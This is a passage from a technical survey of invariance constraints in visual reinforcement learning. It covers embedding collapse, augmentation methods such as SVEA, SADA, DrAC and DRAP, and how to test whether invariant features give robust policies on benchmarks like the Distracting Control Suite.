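Sparse rewards cause a more basic problem. If every reward so far is zero because the agent has not yet found its goal, an encoder that gives all states the same features makes the loss exactly zero. The agent then cannot distinguish the states it must pass through to reach the goal. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, call this embedding collapse and show that nearly constant rewards can cause it too. CartPole's constant reward therefore carries some of the same risk. They also identify the opposite failure, where features grow without limit.

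Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent that growth by capping the size of the feature vectors. To counter collapse, they give the agent a bonus for reaching states where its model predicts badly, which encourages it to explore. They also require that the action leading from one observation to the next be recoverable from the features. This second signal does not depend on rewards, but it mainly preserves information about things the agent can influence. With these changes, the method solved visually distracting control tasks on which earlier methods had failed.

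*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the metric's difference in observed rewards with a difference in predicted rewards. It proves that, under its assumptions, the average distance between states in a region without rewards then stays above zero. That rules out complete collapse, but states that need different actions could still end up too close together.

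## How invariance constraints affect training speed and stability

An invariance constraint can speed up training, slow it down or make it fail. The outcome depends largely on which parts of the learning algorithm receive the varied observations.

### Colour noise in a Q-target

In supervised learning, a person labels a photograph once, and the label stays correct if the background changes. A Q-learning agent has no such labels. It trains towards a Q-target, which it computes from the reward and its own estimate of the next state's value:

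Q-target = r + γ · maxₐ Q(next observation, a).

If the network's value estimate for the next state varies with the background, the target varies too. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values the same next state at 50 on a white background and 56 on a pink one. The target is then 50.5 on white and 56.44 on pink, so colour alone changes it by about 5.9.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Slaoui and colleagues' randomised CartPole agent had a standard deviation of 6.2 across colours. Their penalised agent used only white images for its targets, which kept this noise out of its training and may help to explain why it learned faster.

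The maximum in the Q-target can turn random errors in the value estimates into an upward bias, whereas random errors in fixed labels tend to cancel out over many examples. Suppose two actions are both worth 50, and colour moves each estimate up or down by 6 independently. At least one estimate is 56 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 53. The network learns this overestimate, which then raises the targets of earlier states. SAC counters the bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but its targets can still vary with colour.

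The agent's policy also affects how much data it collects in each domain. If half the episodes are white and half are pink, but the pole stays up for 200 steps on white and 20 on pink, only 9% of the recorded frames are pink. The agent therefore has fewer examples of the colour it handles worse.

Small changes to the images can still speed up training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists better sample efficiency (more learning from the same experience) as a benefit of altering images, while *DeGuV* (2025) lists worse sample efficiency as a drawback. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) distinguishes weak alterations from strong ones, which reconciles the two claims. Weak alterations, such as moving the image by a few pixels, speed up learning but add little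 generalisation. Strong ones, such as the randomly redrawn network layer that Lee and colleagues used, can improve generalisation but often slow training or make the value estimates diverge.

### Stable targets for altered images

Hansen and colleagues attribute the instability to two causes. First, earlier methods altered the next image as well as the current one, so the Q-target changed with each random alteration. The second cause is over-regularisation. When the agent cannot yet predict values well, large errors on altered images dominate its training and worsen its estimates for the original images too.

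Their method, SVEA, computes the target q only from the original next image. It then trains the Q-network towards that target from both versions of the current image:

L = α(Q(s, a) − q)² + β(Q(s′, a) − q)²,

where s is the original image, s′ is the altered one, and α and β are usually both 0.5. If the target is 50 and the estimates are 48 and 44, the loss is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 36 = 20.

With equal weights, some algebra turns the loss into

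L = (average of the two estimates − q)² + ¼(Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a))².

In the example, the two terms are 16 and 4. SVEA's loss therefore includes an invariance penalty on the Q-value of the recorded action, although not as a separate term. The survey calls training on altered inputs implicit regularisation and adding a penalty to the loss explicit regularisation, but the two overlap in SVEA.

SVEA trains the actor, the network that chooses actions, only on original images. The actor and critic share an encoder, and only the critic's loss updates it. If the critic's training makes the shared features insensitive to colour, the actor should benefit without training on altered images.

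Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ on five control tasks under six kinds of image augmentation, with five runs per combination. SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA's sample efficiency by averaging over more augmented copies of each image, but this took about six times as much wall-clock time.

The table shows average results over five runs for a simulated walker and a simulated robot arm. The second and third agents trained with the random network layer. The walker's test used new colours, and the arm's tests also changed the lighting, background and camera position.

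| Agent | Walking return, training / test | Reaching success, training / test | Pushing success, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 892 / 520 | 100% / 60% | 76% / 26% |
| DrQ with strong alterations | 560 / 569 | 59% / 77% | 13% / 12% |
| SVEA | 833 / 760 | 100% / 89% | 72% / 48% |

Strong alterations lowered DrQ's training performance on all three tasks, though they improved its test results on the reaching task. SVEA kept most or all of the training performance and had the best test results.

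SVEA beat every earlier method in 12 of 15 tests with new colours or video backgrounds. It used the random layer for the colour tests and blended each image with an unrelated picture for the video tests. On the walking task with easy videos, SVEA scored 819 with blending but only 612 with the random layer, below plain DrQ's 682. When videos replaced the floor as well as the background, SVEA's score fell to 377 even with blending.

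### Rotations and shifts

SVEA's indirect training of the actor works less well for geometric changes, such as rotating or shifting the image. A convolutional encoder, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole image, and its output keeps the image's layout. If the pole appears further to the right, the encoder's responses to it move right too. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) point out in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that an actor trained only on original images has never received the resulting features as input.

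They also identify a weakness in SVEA that applies to colour. Its loss requires correct Q-values for altered images, but the critic's later layers can produce these without the encoder learning invariant features. The encoder's features may therefore still differ between colours, and the actor doesn't use the critic layers that correct for this.

Their method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images as well, with the loss

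−Q(original image, π(original or altered image)).

In SADA, the actor proposes an action from a rotated image, and the critic evaluates that action using the upright version. The actor thus learns to handle rotation without relying on the critic's less certain estimates for rotated images. SADA trains the critic as SVEA does, with targets from original images.

Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on six control tasks with six kinds of alteration, including rotations of up to 180°, and tested them on 12 sets of changed scenes. The table gives average returns over five runs.

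| Method | Geometric tests | Colour and video tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 184 | 322 | 253 |
| DrQ with all inputs altered | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| SADA without altered images for the critic | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |

Training the actor on altered images accounts for most of the gain on the geometric tests, while altering the inputs to both the actor and the critic improves results on the colour and video tests. Giving the critic altered images as well during the actor's update lowered the overall score from 674 to 496. SADA scored below plain DrQ on the running cheetah with mildly changed colours, with 252 against 341.

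A large rotation is safe only if the image still shows which way is up. A hanging pole turned by 180° looks like a balanced one unless the floor or another cue distinguishes them. SADA scored about 745 on a pole swing-up task with rotated images, so those images probably contained such a cue.

When agents plan ahead, an error in the first features can also grow with each prediction, because they repeatedly apply a learned model that predicts the next features from the current features and action. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, found that strongly altering every training image gave only 48% of their full method's score on the control tasks.

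VIGOR strongly alters the images in half of each batch and only slightly shifts those in the other half. It trains the model to predict, from either half, the features of a slightly shifted next image. According to Park and colleagues, this prediction loss can make the encoder drift, so a second loss pulls the features of a strongly altered image towards those of its weakly altered version. The second loss scales each feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance, so shrinking the features cannot lower it.

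On six control tasks with unseen distractions, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 599 for the planning agent it was built on and 752 for the next-best method. Its lead was larger in robot manipulation, where it scored 132 against 92.

### Why PPO needs a different approach

PPO learns from actions that the agent has already taken. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The policy changes while it trains on a batch, so PPO weights each action by the ratio

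π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Suppose the old policy chose "left" after receiving the original image, and training then substitutes an altered version. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.4 on the altered one, the ratio of new to old probabilities is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 before any update, when it should be 1.

PPO limits how far a batch can move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, commonly to 20% either way. If "left" turned out badly and its ratio is 0.5, PPO treats its probability as having already fallen far enough and learns nothing from the mistake. If an alteration to the observation doubles the probability of a good action, PPO likewise fails to reinforce it.

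Recomputing the old probability from the altered image would bring the ratio back to 1, but the actions would still have been sampled using the original image. The agent chose "left" 80% of the time on the original image and would have chosen it 40% of the time on the altered one, so the update would average over the wrong mix of actions.

DrAC, the method by Raileanu and colleagues that penalises differences in both policy and value, avoids the problem by keeping altered images out of the PPO loss. It minimises

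L_PPO(s) + λ[D_KL + (V(s) − V(s′))²],

where D_KL is the KL divergence between the action probabilities for the original image s and the altered image s′, and V is the estimated value. The recorded actions and their probabilities all belong to the original images, so the PPO update remains correct. The altered images affect training only through the penalties.

Raileanu and colleagues trained DrAC on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on new levels. The most useful alteration varied by game, so they also developed ways to choose it automatically. Their approach improved test performance by about 40% over PPO. Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so this gain reflects more than invariance to colours and backgrounds.

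The direct approach can fail badly on large robot models. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, used PPO to improve two pretrained models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on ten simulated tasks. They blended camera images with random photographs during updates, but the robot always acted on clean images. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the number of passes through the large vision-language network per training step.

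| Network given altered images | π0.5, usual / changed scenes | GR00T, usual / changed scenes | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2 / 73.9 | 95.4 / 66.0 | 1 |
| Actor and critic | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1 |
| Actor only | 11.0 / 4.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2 |
| Critic only | 98.0 / 81.7 | 97.4 / 66.0 | 2 |

Training collapsed whenever the actor received altered images. Grooten and Vanschoren think this made PPO clip too many of its updates, which is consistent with the ratio problem. SADA can train its actor on altered images because its critic evaluates the actor's current action rather than a recorded one. This probably explains part of the conflict between the two results, although the networks are also very different. Peng, Fu and colleagues improved π0.5 by adding a KL penalty to PPO, so an actor can learn from altered images under PPO if the images are used in a penalty.

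The gain from altering only the critic's images is not evidence for invariant features. Grooten and Vanschoren froze the vision-language network and trained the actor on clean images alone, so the altered images could help the actor only by changing how the critic valued its actions. Each result also comes from a single training run. Evaluating the same trained model twice gave scores that differed by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but these differences do not measure variation between training runs.

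The best alteration again depended on the model. Shifting the critic's images raised GR00T's success in changed scenes from 66.0% to 76.0%, though blending had not helped GR00T. For π0.5, every blending strength from 10% to 90% beat no alteration, and 50% worked best. On both models, combining shifting and blending did worse than using the better of the two alone.

### Training the encoder first

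Another option is to teach the encoder to ignore visual variation before reinforcement learning begins. Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization*, call their version DRAP. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions in the simulator, which renders each state both with randomisation and in a plain standard form.
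2. An encoder turns three successive randomised frames into 50 features. A decoder tries to redraw the plain frames from them.
3. A small network uses the features and the last action to predict the next features, from which the same decoder redraws the next plain frames. This encourages the encoder to keep information about motion.
4. Reinforcement learning starts with the trained encoder, discards the decoder and continues to adjust the encoder.

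Like the penalty that Slaoui and colleagues use, DRAP needs paired observations. But an encoder that outputs the same features for every image cannot reduce DRAP's loss to zero, because the decoder cannot redraw the pole from features that don't encode its position.

Amiranashvili and colleagues tested DRAP on six control tasks with random textures on every object and slightly varied camera positions. RAD is an algorithm similar to DrQ that crops images at random. The contrastive method pretrains the encoder with a contrastive loss on images of each state under two randomisations. The table gives average returns over three runs.

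| Method | Cart-pole | Cheetah | Finger | Ball | Reacher | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 257 | 179 | 286 | 874 | 299 | 670 | 428 |
| RAD | 214 | 158 | 661 | 375 | 789 | 596 | 466 |
| DrQ with contrastive pre-training | 234 | 234 | 941 | 656 | 829 | 574 | 578 |
| DrQ with DRAP | 565 | 227 | 787 | 940 | 896 | 799 | 702 |

All methods had 500,000 simulator steps, including the 100,000 that the pretrained agents used to collect images, but the comparison does not count the computing time for 200,000 pre-training updates. Some results varied widely between runs, such as DrQ's score of 286 on the finger task, which had a standard deviation of 405.

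Amiranashvili and colleagues then trained a robot arm to stack one small block on another, using PPO and a handful of demonstrations. An earlier system had succeeded in 90% of simulated trials, but random background colours cut this to 48%, even when the randomisation increased gradually. With DRAP and full randomisation from the start, success was 29 percentage points higher. Random actions would rarely have reached the important states, so the agent collected its pre-training images by starting from points in the demonstrations. This took 250,000 steps, compared with about 10 million for learning the task.

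On a real arm, the DRAP policy succeeded in 60% of trials across six backgrounds, compared with 15% for the earlier system. These figures exclude the red, blue and black backgrounds, which resembled the blocks or gripper, and the policy failed on all three. Counting them as zero would lower DRAP's average to 40%.

Pre-training worked best when used only to initialise the encoder. Freezing the encoder, lowering its learning rate and keeping the DRAP loss during reinforcement learning each gave worse results on the control tasks. One likely reason is that the encoder has to adapt to states that a skilled agent visits but random actions seldom reach.

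### When to apply the constraint and what it costs

An invariance penalty is most dangerous when no other training signal makes the encoder keep information. When rewards are sparse, features can therefore collapse under a paired penalty, as they can with bisimulation. In such tasks, pretraining with a loss that preserves information about the scene is safer, as is starting with a small penalty and raising it once the agent has started to earn rewards. DARL also raises its adversarial penalty gradually, but it does so because its classifier is unreliable at first.

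Features can collapse quickly when an encoder is trained only to predict future features. *JEPA Policy* (2026) uses imitation learning to train a robot policy's encoder with two losses, one for predicting actions and one for predicting future features. Without the action loss, the feature-prediction loss fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps, and the features soon varied along only a few directions. With both losses, the features did not collapse.

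At least one task-dependent loss should therefore train the encoder. *JEPA for RL* (2025) suggests using the actor and critic losses, or adding a term that rewards variation among the features in a batch. SVEA uses only the critic's loss, because the actor's changing gradients could interfere with value estimation. With a paired penalty, it can also help to hold the reference image's features fixed while pulling the others towards them, as VIGOR does with its weakly altered images. The penalty then cannot directly pull the reference features towards less reliable ones.

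How much computation a method needs depends on how it makes and processes its pairs of images. Altering a recorded image avoids the second rendering that Slaoui and colleagues' penalty needs. Hansen and colleagues describe SVEA as needing no extra passes because it processes both versions together, but the critic's batch still contains twice as many images. VIGOR splits the batch to keep its original size. For the large models that Grooten and Vanschoren trained, altering only the critic's images doubled the passes through the most computationally demanding network.

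This extra computation can make training slower overall, even when the agent learns more per step. Suppose rendering takes 30% of training time and the encoder 40%. Doubling both makes each step take 1.7 times as long, so the method has to learn in about 59% of the usual number of steps to match the original training time.

A penalty can also reduce accuracy in the reference domain. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) measured this for a model that predicts the results of robot actions written in different notations. A consistency penalty raised the worst-case agreement between notations from 0.779 to 0.995, but accuracy in selecting actions in the standard notation fell from 44.3% to 41.1%. A designer can check for the same trade-off by training a second agent without the penalty and comparing both agents' returns in the reference domain throughout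 training.

If the penalised agent's return falls behind, its features may have collapsed. *JEPA for RL* reports that the features' average variance within a batch drops below 10⁻⁷ after collapse. That threshold depends on scale, so uniformly small features can fall below it without losing information. Counting the directions in which the features vary avoids this problem. Matching scores can also mislead, because they can be high after collapse. In the *JEPA Policy* experiment, the predicted features identified the right future 97.6% of the time after collapse, compared with 52.5% in normal training.

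Features that pass these checks can still omit information the agent needs. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that features can avoid collapse yet be insensitive to differences that matter for the task. In CartPole, they might vary with the cart's position but hardly at all with the pole's angle. To test for this, one can train a new network to predict the angle from the frozen features. If it fails, but a network trained on the unpenalised agent's features succeeds, the penalty is probably too strong or the pairs differ in more than colour.

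## Testing whether invariant features give robust policies

A convincing test has to measure both how invariant the features are and the return in new domains, in agents that differ only in the invariance constraint. Features can become invariant while the return stays low, and the return can rise for reasons unrelated to the features.

### Measures of invariance

Researchers often show invariance with a t-SNE plot, which maps each image's features to a point on a page and is designed to keep close neighbours together. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots 10 states of a cart-pole task, each with 40 unseen backgrounds. Images of the same state cluster together, and different states stay apart. A second plot shows a single state with 80 backgrounds, whose points draw together during training. Collapse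 would also draw these points together, so the second plot alone cannot rule it out. Because t-SNE distorts distances, cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters also have no reliable meaning.

We can measure invariance by the distance between the features of paired observations, instead of judging it from a picture. Dividing by the typical distance between different states corrects for scale, but still weights every direction in feature space equally. Suppose an agent has two features and pushes left whenever the first is positive. If a state has features (0.05, 3) on white and (−0.05, 3) on pink, the distance is only 0.1, but the agent reverses its action. The agent would take the same action on both backgrounds in a state with features (2, 3) on white and (2, 5) on pink, even though the distance is 2.

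For each image, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, found the five others with the closest features and counted how many showed the same background. If the features don't depend on the background, this number should be no higher than chance. This tests whether the background affects the feature space, but not whether the policy responds to it.

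A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the nuisance parameter from frozen features. With four equally common background colours, a probe on perfectly invariant features would be right 25% of the time. A score near chance is weaker evidence of invariance when the probe is simple, since a linear classifier can miss information that a larger network would find. A high score doesn't show that the policy uses the information. In Gerigk and colleagues' task-scrubbing experiments, probes could still identify the task after the robots' behaviour had stopped depending on the camera angle. The probe's test images should also show the same states in every domain, or the probe may predict the domain from the states instead of the colours.

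Lee and colleagues used cycle-consistency, a measure from Aytar and colleagues of whether two recordings of the same task line up in feature space. For example, frame 40 of a game played against a desert background might have features closest to those of frame 52 in a game played against a space background. If the desert frame closest to that frame 52 is frame 39, 40 or 41, frame 40 is cycle-consistent. A stricter three-way version matches each frame through two other recordings and back, in both orders.

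Collapsed features score badly on this measure because every frame has the same nearest neighbour, so hardly any frame returns to where it started. But wrong matches can score well. If an encoder matched the frames of one recording to those of the other in reverse order, every frame would return to its starting point and the score would be 100%, even though the agent confused the beginning of the level with the end.

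The A-distance summarises how well a classifier can tell two domains apart:

A-distance = 2(1 − 2e),

where e is the classifier's error rate. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 if it makes no mistakes. Rescaling the features hardly affects it, but it has the same weaknesses as a probe. It also rises when two places really are different. A corridor and a field have different layouts, and features that describe the layout correctly will give them away.

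### Conditions for a fair test

The agents with and without the penalty should train on the same randomisation, for the same number of steps and with similar tuning effort. Otherwise, the penalised agent may do better simply because it saw more varied images. Slaoui and colleagues give no score for ordinary randomisation in their racing-game result. Peng, Fu and colleagues come closer because they added their KL penalty to ordinary randomisation, but their penalised agent also learned from images with pasted backgrounds. A stricter comparison would have trained the unpenalised agent on those images too.

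The test domains should include unseen domains both inside and outside the training range, with results reported separately for each group. An average over both can hide failures like the one on dark greys in CartPole.

Both the level and the spread of the returns matter. Suppose one CartPole agent scores 200, 200, 190, 180 and 130 on five test colours, and another scores 110 on all five. The second agent's returns have no spread, but the first agent is better on every colour. Reporting the average return and the return on the worst domain shows this.

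Finally, training the same agent again with a different random seed can give quite a different result, and this variation can't be measured by running more test episodes on one trained agent. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 5√(2/n) points with n runs of each, which is 4.1 points for three runs and 2.2 for ten. The difference would have to exceed about 11 points with three runs, or about 5 with ten, to be significant in a standard t-test at the 5% level.

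### Random inputs and the penalty in CoinRun

Lee and colleagues' work is a useful test case because they tried their random inputs both with and without a feature penalty. They randomise images with a convolutional layer, which computes each colour value of the new image as a weighted sum of the 27 colour values in a three-by-three patch of pixels (three per pixel). The weights are the same everywhere in the image, so edges stay roughly where they were while colours and fine textures change. The method draws new random weights for every training iteration and leaves the image unaltered with a probability of 10%.

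The agent both acts and learns on these altered images. The action probabilities that PPO records therefore belong to the images it trains on, which avoids the mismatch that ruins other attempts to combine PPO with altered images. The full loss is

L = L_PPO(altered image) + β‖h(altered image) − h(original image)‖²,

where h is the output of the last hidden layer and β is 0.002. Lee and colleagues call the second term a feature-matching loss. It is the same squared distance that Slaoui and colleagues use, but their agent acts only in the reference domain. At test time, the agent passes each image through 10 random layers and averages the resulting action probabilities.

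Lee and colleagues illustrated their method with an image-classification experiment. They trained a network on images of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on images of dark dogs and bright cats. The ordinary network was right 40.3% of the time, worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on brightness. Converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy to 70.9%, and their method raised it to 84.4%.

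In the main ablation, agents trained for 100 million steps on one level of CoinRun with one background, and were tested on the same level with other backgrounds. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations over three runs. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, was the best of the seven standard techniques tested.

| Agent | Success, training background | Success, new backgrounds | Two-way cycle-consistency | Three-way cycle-consistency |
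|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 ± 0.0 | 34.6 ± 4.5 | 18.9 ± 10.9 | 4.4 ± 2.2 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 100 ± 0.0 | 43.1 ± 1.4 | 32.2 ± 3.1 | 15.6 ± 3.1 |
| PPO with random inputs | 95.0 ± 7.1 | 76.7 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 4.4 | 39.3 ± 8.5 |
| PPO with random inputs and penalty | 100 ± 0.0 | 78.1 ± 3.5 | 67.8 ± 6.2 | 43.3 ± 4.7 |

Random inputs added 42.1 points to the success rate on new backgrounds, and the penalty added another 1.4. The standard error of the second gain is about 2.2 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.4 points would require more than 50 runs of each agent, assuming the spreads in the table are typical.

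Cycle-consistency also barely changed with the penalty, rising by 3.1 points, again within the spread. Because the penalty didn't clearly make the features more invariant, the experiment doesn't show whether more invariance would have helped. A larger β might have had more effect. The ablation does show that varied inputs can produce most of the invariance, and most of the return, without any penalty.

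Success and cycle-consistency rise together in the table, but random inputs changed both, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The other techniques did not always follow the pattern. Batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, gave higher two-way consistency than plain PPO (25.5% against 18.9%) but a slightly lower success rate (31.5% against 34.6%). The spreads are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from these differences.

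The new backgrounds also contain shapes that the random layer could not have produced from the training background, so the test is harder than a change of colours within a known range. On a larger version with 500 training levels and new artwork for the test levels, the full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. PPO with cutout, which covers parts of the image with coloured boxes, succeeded 39.8% of the time.

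### Comparison with ordinary domain randomisation

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with PPO agents trained on several rendered variations of a simulator. In DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional maze game, the agent collects objects within 90 seconds, and the variations combine four floors with four walls. In the robot task, an arm lifts a block, and the variations combine five table colours with five block colours. The table gives total rewards in unseen environments over three runs.

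| Task | PPO, one variation | PPO, many variations | Random inputs and penalty, one variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 variations) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 variations) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method teaches more general features than adding a finite number of environments. But the randomised agents in their experiment saw only 16 or 25 variations, which stayed the same throughout training, while the random layer gave their agent new colours at every iteration. A simulator can also draw a new colour for every surface in every episode, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with that.

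Each advantage over the randomised agent is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs. The comparison also changes both the input and the penalty at once. Judging by the CoinRun ablation, the random inputs may well account for most of the improvement.

### Invariance and information on a real robot

Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023) argue for invariant features in *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, using a robot that walked through real places after training only in simulated homes. The robot learned by imitating a path planner's routes, so the experiment tests the features but not their effect on reinforcement learning. Two pretrained networks convert each camera image into a depth map and a map of object categories. A fixed rule then reduces the categories to navigability, marking each region as free space, an obstacle or unclear. A tree and a wall, for example,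 both become obstacles.

Ai and colleagues compared several inputs in a laboratory, in a corridor, on a pavement and on grassland. The table shows their results averaged over the four places. They used a linear classifier to calculate the A-distances between each place and the simulator.

| Input to the policy | Average A-distance | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 1.87 | 15% |
| Colour image repainted in the simulator's style | 1.81 | 65% |
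| Depth only | 1.34 | 50% |
| Depth and navigability | 1.62 | 90% |

Depth and navigability together have a smaller A-distance than the colour image and a far higher success rate, as the invariance argument predicts. But they are not close to invariant, because at a distance of 1.62 a linear classifier could still tell the real places from the simulator about 90% of the time.

Invariance alone can't explain the results, because depth has the smaller A-distance and the lower success rate. The pavement shows why. With depth only, the robot succeeded there in 20% of trials, probably because a pavement and the ground beside it have much the same depth. With navigability added, it succeeded every time, although the A-distance rose from 1.39 to 1.65. Navigability alone also succeeded every time on the pavement but only 20% of the time on the grassland, where the robot could not judge how far away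 the trees were. (Ai and colleagues swap the names of the two reduced versions in one passage, but their table and their explanation agree on this reading.)

The amount of information each input retains can't fully explain the results either. The policy given the colour image did worst, even though that image contains all the information in the other two maps, which the networks compute from it. Part of the difference may come from pretraining, because the two networks had already learned from large collections of images, whereas the colour-image policy was trained from scratch.

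The comparison between full categories and navigability is better controlled, because both versions use the same pretrained networks and the same depth map. Success in the real places ranged from 20% to 40% with the full categories and from 80% to 100% with navigability. Reducing the categories to navigability also brought the semantic map closer to the simulator's, most of all on the grassland, where the A-distance fell from 1.95 to 1.40. Removing information helped here, presumably because the robot had never met categories such as trees in the simulated homes. This is good evidence for dropping distinctions that don't affect the action, though the success rates come in steps of 20%, which suggests only five trials in each place.

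Ai and colleagues also cite a theorem by which the error in a new domain is at most the sum of the training error, the A-distance and some further terms. Every A-distance they measured is above 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem in the form they give doesn't rule out any error rate.

### Benchmarks with unseen changes

A shared benchmark makes it harder for researchers to choose a test that favours their method. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) extends the DeepMind Control Suite by adding three kinds of nuisance variation to six simulated tasks. It changes the colours of objects, projects videos behind them and moves the camera. Each change can stay fixed for an episode or vary smoothly from frame to frame, and the physics stays the same.

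A number from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the colour and camera changes. At the easy level it is 0.1, so each colour value shifts by up to 0.1 and the camera moves by up to 9° in each direction. The agent also sees four background videos. The medium level doubles all of these. These changes greatly lower standard agents' scores. SAC with random cropping averaged 836 without distractions, but with moving distractions it averaged 270 at the easy level and 89 at the medium level. At the medium level with moving distractions, the best agents barely beat one whose camera pointed away from the task.

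Combined changes lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. One agent kept 80% of its score when only the camera changed, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the backgrounds changed. If these effects had multiplied, it would have kept 68% with all three changes, but it kept 42%. A method tested against one nuisance parameter at a time may therefore look more robust than it is.

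Stone and colleagues also varied the number of background videos used in training. With more videos, agents did worse on the training videos and better on unseen ones, but the improvement soon levelled off. Training with colour changes hardly improved robustness to them, perhaps because agents trained without them already coped fairly well. Adding variation therefore doesn't always remove the need for a better way of learning from it.

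Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, cover a wider range of tasks, with walking robots, robot arms, a dexterous hand, indoor navigation and driving. They put eight algorithms into a common codebase, trained each agent in one fixed environment, and tested it in changed ones over five runs. No algorithm was best everywhere:

- PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on real photographs, did best at indoor navigation and with the dexterous hand.
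- SRM, which removes random bands of coarse or fine detail from training images, did best at driving in changed weather and light.
- SGQN, which trains the agent to rely on the most influential pixels, was the only one to cope with large changes of camera position. It did poorly in first-person tasks, where the agent's own body is not in view.

All eight did poorly when the structure of the scene changed, for example when a car trained on motorways had to drive through tunnels and roundabouts. They also did poorly when a policy trained on one robot arm had to control another. Unlike changes in nuisance parameters such as colour, these changes can alter which action is best or what an action does, so even an encoder that ignores colour perfectly does not protect against them.

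In the driving experiments, DrQ coped with the changed weather better than expected. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the trained agent had begun to produce much the same actions whatever image it received. Such an agent would ignore the road but still pass any test of whether its actions depend on the weather, so passing such a test doesn't show that an agent drives well.

RL-ViGen removes many accidental differences between implementations, but the algorithms still differ in their training images, pretraining and losses. The benchmark can therefore rank whole methods but can't isolate how much invariance helps, which ablations are better suited to measure.

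### Separating the training objective from the data

Freed and colleagues give one of the clearer recent comparisons on the Distracting Control Suite. Their method, VIBES, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on the model's predictions. Dreamer normally learns its features by reconstructing images, which encourages it to store every detail of the background. VIBES instead maximises

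Σₜ [log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)],

where z stands for the features, a for the action and r for the reward. The model p predicts the next features from the current ones, while an adversary q predicts them from all past images and actions. If q does better, the current features lack something useful, and training pushes the encoder to include it. The last term requires the features to predict the reward.

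The objective therefore groups situations by what follows from them, as bisimulation does, but Freed and colleagues point out that it doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping background information. A bottleneck encourages the encoder to discard this information. The encoder outputs only 50 numbers, whose overall size is fixed, and the method adds random noise to each.

VIBES trained for 500,000 steps at the easy level, with moving distractions of all three kinds, and was tested on four new videos. Over five runs, it averaged 701 ± 29 (a 95% confidence interval). The next-best method, HRSSM, averaged 599 ± 58, and the standard DreamerV3 averaged 277 ± 10. On the walking task, however, VIBES scored 574, against 744 for a contrastive method called CoRe, whose score comes from an earlier paper.

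The ablations kept VIBES's architecture and changed the objective. The average score fell to 606 ± 27 without the adversary and to 417 ± 49 with image reconstruction. All three versions trained in the same distracting environments, so a wider choice of domains doesn't explain the 284-point difference between full VIBES and the reconstruction version. That difference is strong evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't quite test invariance, because predicting rewards and future features may improve the agent in other ways. The reconstruction version was also no worse at walking, where it scored 639.

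Wang and colleagues use a more direct constraint. Their method, T2RD, splits the encoder's output into 100 "content" numbers, which the policy uses, and 100 "style" numbers, which it doesn't. Three losses train the split:

- A consistency loss reduces the squared distance between the content of an original image and that of an altered copy.
- A reconstruction loss rebuilds the original image's features from the altered copy's content and the original's style. Any altered colour left in the content would make this harder.
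- A prediction loss uses the altered copy's content and the agent's action to predict the content of the next original image. It is meant to keep what matters for control.

T2RD had the best average score over five runs in 9 of 15 combinations of control task and visual change. In the hardest video test, it scored 725 on a cart-pole task and 833 on spinning an object with a robot finger. SVEA, which trains on altered images without changing its Q-targets, scored 393 and 335. However, T2RD altered half its images with a random convolution and blended the other half with photographs, while SVEA used only one kind of alteration.

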